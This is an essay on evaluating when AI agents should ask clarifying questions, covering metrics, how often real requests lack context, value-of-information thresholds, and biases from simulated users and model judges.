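Measuring only task success rewards lucky guesses. If a missing fact has two equally likely values, an agent that always guesses will succeed half the time, and its pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, will be 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). Measuring only how often an agent asks on incomplete tasks rewards indiscriminate questions, since an agent that questions every request scores 100%. Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions, but testing whether an agent knows when not to ask also requires tasks with no missing information.

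It also matters when a test scores the agent's plan, because feedback can reveal a gap that the agent missed. In Ask2Decide, the operator can reject a plan, and the agent may then revise it twice. GLM-5.3 Flash averaged only 0.6 questions per task, yet its loss fell from 0.98 on the first plan to 0.62 on the last. The other three models started between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. Tang and colleagues sensibly use the first plan to judge how well a model asks questions and the last to measure recovery.

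### How often real requests have gaps

The share of a model's questions that are needed depends on how often requests lack a needed fact. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests do, and that the model asks a question in 80% of those cases and in 10% of the other 900. It asks 80 + 90 = 170 questions, of which only 47% are needed. To raise that share to 90% while still catching 80% of the incomplete requests, it would have to ask questions on only about 1% of the complete ones.

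Suppose a model asks a question on 80% of requests that lack a necessary fact and on 10% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 requests lacked a fact, the model would ask 400 needed questions and 50 needless ones, so 89% of its questions would be needed. If only 20 requests lacked one, 14% would be needed. A benchmark in which half the tasks are incomplete can therefore greatly understate how much a model's needless questions will annoy its users.

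Estimates of how many real queries lack context depend on what counts as a gap. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare chatbots. It labeled 18% of them, such as "What is the best team in the league?", as missing essential information, and 2% as ambiguous. But three models all classified 1,881 of the queries (53%) as needing further context. The larger figure includes many requests where context would only improve the answer, such as a request for a pumpkin pie recipe that doesn't mention the number of guests. Both figures rely on language models' classifications, and the queries come from evaluation datasets, which may not reflect everyday use.

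Coding requests show more clearly how an incomplete request differs from a harmful gap. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) examined the opening requests of 718 real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, at most adding something like a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in two widely used benchmarks were that sparse. The researchers then cut 381 benchmark tasks down to match the real requests. Across seven models, the average success rate fell 6.4 percentage points, from about 47% to 40%.

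The agents therefore lost about one in seven of the tasks they would have solved, although nearly all the requests now left out information. The agents must have inferred most of what they needed or found it in the code. The loss may be somewhat larger in practice, because a task that an agent fails anyway can't reveal the effect of an omission.

Stating the desired behavior raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining the motivation raised success on new features by up to 7 points. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. Only 5% of real requests stated the desired behavior or the motivation. A realistic test could therefore create gaps that matter by removing the desired behavior, after checking each task, and create harmless gaps by removing the reproduction steps.

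Opening requests also overstate how much context users leave out over a whole session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine it as they go. No single estimate of how often context is missing will suit every use, so a benchmark should report what share of a model's questions would be necessary at several assumed rates.

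### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected loss that an answer would avert exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, express this rule with ideas from decision theory. Let b be the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) the expected value of the best action under those beliefs. If the agent asks question q, it will receive answer y with probability p(y) and then hold the updated beliefs b_y. The value of the question is

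VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent picks the question with the highest value, asks it if that value exceeds the cost c, and otherwise acts.

In the simplest case, the user's answer removes all of the agent's uncertainty. Suppose a question takes c minutes of the user's time, and the agent's best guess has probability p of being wrong and would then take L minutes to fix. Asking saves p × L minutes of fixing on average, so the agent should ask when p is greater than c/L. For example, if a question takes one minute and a wrong rate in a draft invoice takes two minutes to fix, the agent should ask only if its guess is more likely wrong than right. If the invoice goes straight to the client and an error takes 100 minutes to sort out, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1%.

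Users also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyzes a choice between two options in which the user's answer is wrong with probability ε and the agent follows it regardless. The threshold then rises to c/L + ε. If users are wrong 5% of the time, an agent whose own guess has a 3% chance of being wrong shouldn't defer to them, however high the stakes.

The same reasoning shows how readily a detector of missing context should trigger a question. The table uses the same 1,000 requests, 100 of which lack a fact, and compares the original detector setting with a strict and a lenient one. Each question takes one minute, and the model guesses wrong whenever the detector fails to flag a missing fact. The last three columns give the total minutes lost if each wrong guess wastes 2, 10 or 60 minutes.

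| Setting | Gaps caught | Needless questions | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Strict | 50 | 9 | **159** | 559 | 3,059 |
| Original | 80 | 90 | 210 | **370** | 1,370 |
| Lenient | 95 | 360 | 465 | 505 | **755** |
| Always ask | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each of the three settings is best at a different level of stakes. When a wrong guess wastes an hour, the model asks 455 questions under the best setting, and four fifths of them are unnecessary. When a wrong guess wastes more than 109 minutes, the model should ask every time. A single score at one threshold doesn't show how the best setting changes with the stakes, so a benchmark should report the total loss for a range of amounts of time wasted per wrong guess.

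Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. A fixed confidence threshold treats the two alike, while their rule allows more questions about the disease. However, the model has to supply the probabilities itself, so the rule misses any possibility the model doesn't generate, as do the methods based on imagined clarifications.

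### Simulated users who help too much or too little

Most tests of clarifying questions use a simulated user because people are slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers rarely got annoyed and tended to give complete details at once, which leaves an agent fewer gaps to notice. For example, a simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, where a person would just say they need help with a return.

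The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a 9-point difference that is large enough to reorder many rankings.

Simulated users can make a test harder or easier than real users would. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulations, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so some in the lowest group were probably just unlucky, which exaggerates the first difference but doesn't explain the second. The agent also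 succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a disparity that a single simulated customer can't reveal.

Ask2Decide shows both problems within the same conversations. With an ordinary simulated operator, 48.5% of the agent's first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% when 19 people played the operator. After a wrong plan, the simulated operator left the fact needed to correct it out of only 7% of replies, while people left it out of 43%, often saying only that the plan was wrong. Slightly more of the final plans were therefore feasible with the simulated operator. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a more realistic operator, which left the fact out of 48% of such replies. But the participants were reading from notes, whereas a real dispatcher might forget a fact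 or volunteer it.

Some simulated users are too literal. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a question such as "any requirements for your meal?" may relate to several hidden details, but the simulated user reveals only the one it matches precisely. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) must reply "That is irrelevant" if the background information doesn't contain the answer. A real person would probably guess what the agent meant. These rules make results repeatable, but they also reward agents for learning to phrase questions for a machine.

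Simulated users can also reveal too much despite strict instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited a simulated user that was told to give one detail at a time. In conversations with one of the assistants, 31% of the simulated user's answers contained two or more hidden details. Kamiński and colleagues prevented such leaks by having a language model only choose which hidden detail answers a question, while a program sent that detail word for word.

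A simulator can also sound human but behave differently from real users. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators could tell real users from a general-purpose model in over 98% of cases, but did no better than chance against a model trained to simulate users. But *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulator can match people on average while mixing up those who would buy and those who wouldn't. For a test of missing context, the important comparison is whether simulated users reveal the same facts as real users after the same questions.

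Zhou and colleagues recommend running all the tasks with simulated users, having people do a smaller set that covers every subject and level of difficulty, and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. It would also make sense to use both a literal simulator and a talkative one, since an agent that ranks first with both is less likely to do so because of one simulator's habits. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) also checks each conversation for leaked answers and contradictions, and reports the results separately from the assistant's score.

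### Judges and artificial gaps

In large tests, a language model usually judges whether a question targets a gap or whether a reply states an assumption. Its small errors can add up. The judge in HiL-Bench accepts 91% of valid questions, so an agent that asks one valid question about each of four gaps gets all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴), unless it rephrases the questions that were rejected. Only 3% of the questions the judge accepts are invalid.

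A model used as a judge can be more biased on some labels than on others. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated an agent's conversations as much more human-like than participants did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Researchers should therefore compare the judge with people on each label they need, separately for tasks with and without missing context. A judge that often mistakes a polite closing question for a request for missing information will make the agent seem to ask needlessly.

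Evaluators also need the missing context. A favorable answer to "Is coffee good for you?" looks fine to an evaluator who doesn't know that the user has high blood pressure. When Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators the user's background along with the question, agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the ranking of some pairs of models reversed.

Even a perfect judge can't correct for unrealistic gaps in a test. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes 599 incomplete requests that researchers made by deleting details that a tool requires, so that "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" becomes "What is the weather?" A simple program could notice that the weather tool's required location field is empty. But when a request depends on an unwritten company rule, there is no empty field to show that the rule is missing.

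Labels for artificial gaps can also be wrong. Eight people checked the conversations that Kamiński and colleagues had generated and found that some supposedly necessary details only confirmed what anyone would assume. The researchers corrected the labels and dropped 81 of 504 conversations. Without this check, the test would have penalized models for sensibly going ahead without those details.

Ask2Decide tests more realistic gaps because it starts from the reasons that records are incomplete, such as a truck that broke down this morning, a nurse's lapsed certificate or an unwritten rule that everyone knows. Researchers could find more gaps in real sessions, where a user's correction to an agent halfway through a task often shows what the first request left out. They could then rerun the task from the start to see whether a model asks for the missing information. This would miss gaps that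 lead to errors users never discover, such as a wrong rate on an invoice that the client paid without comment.
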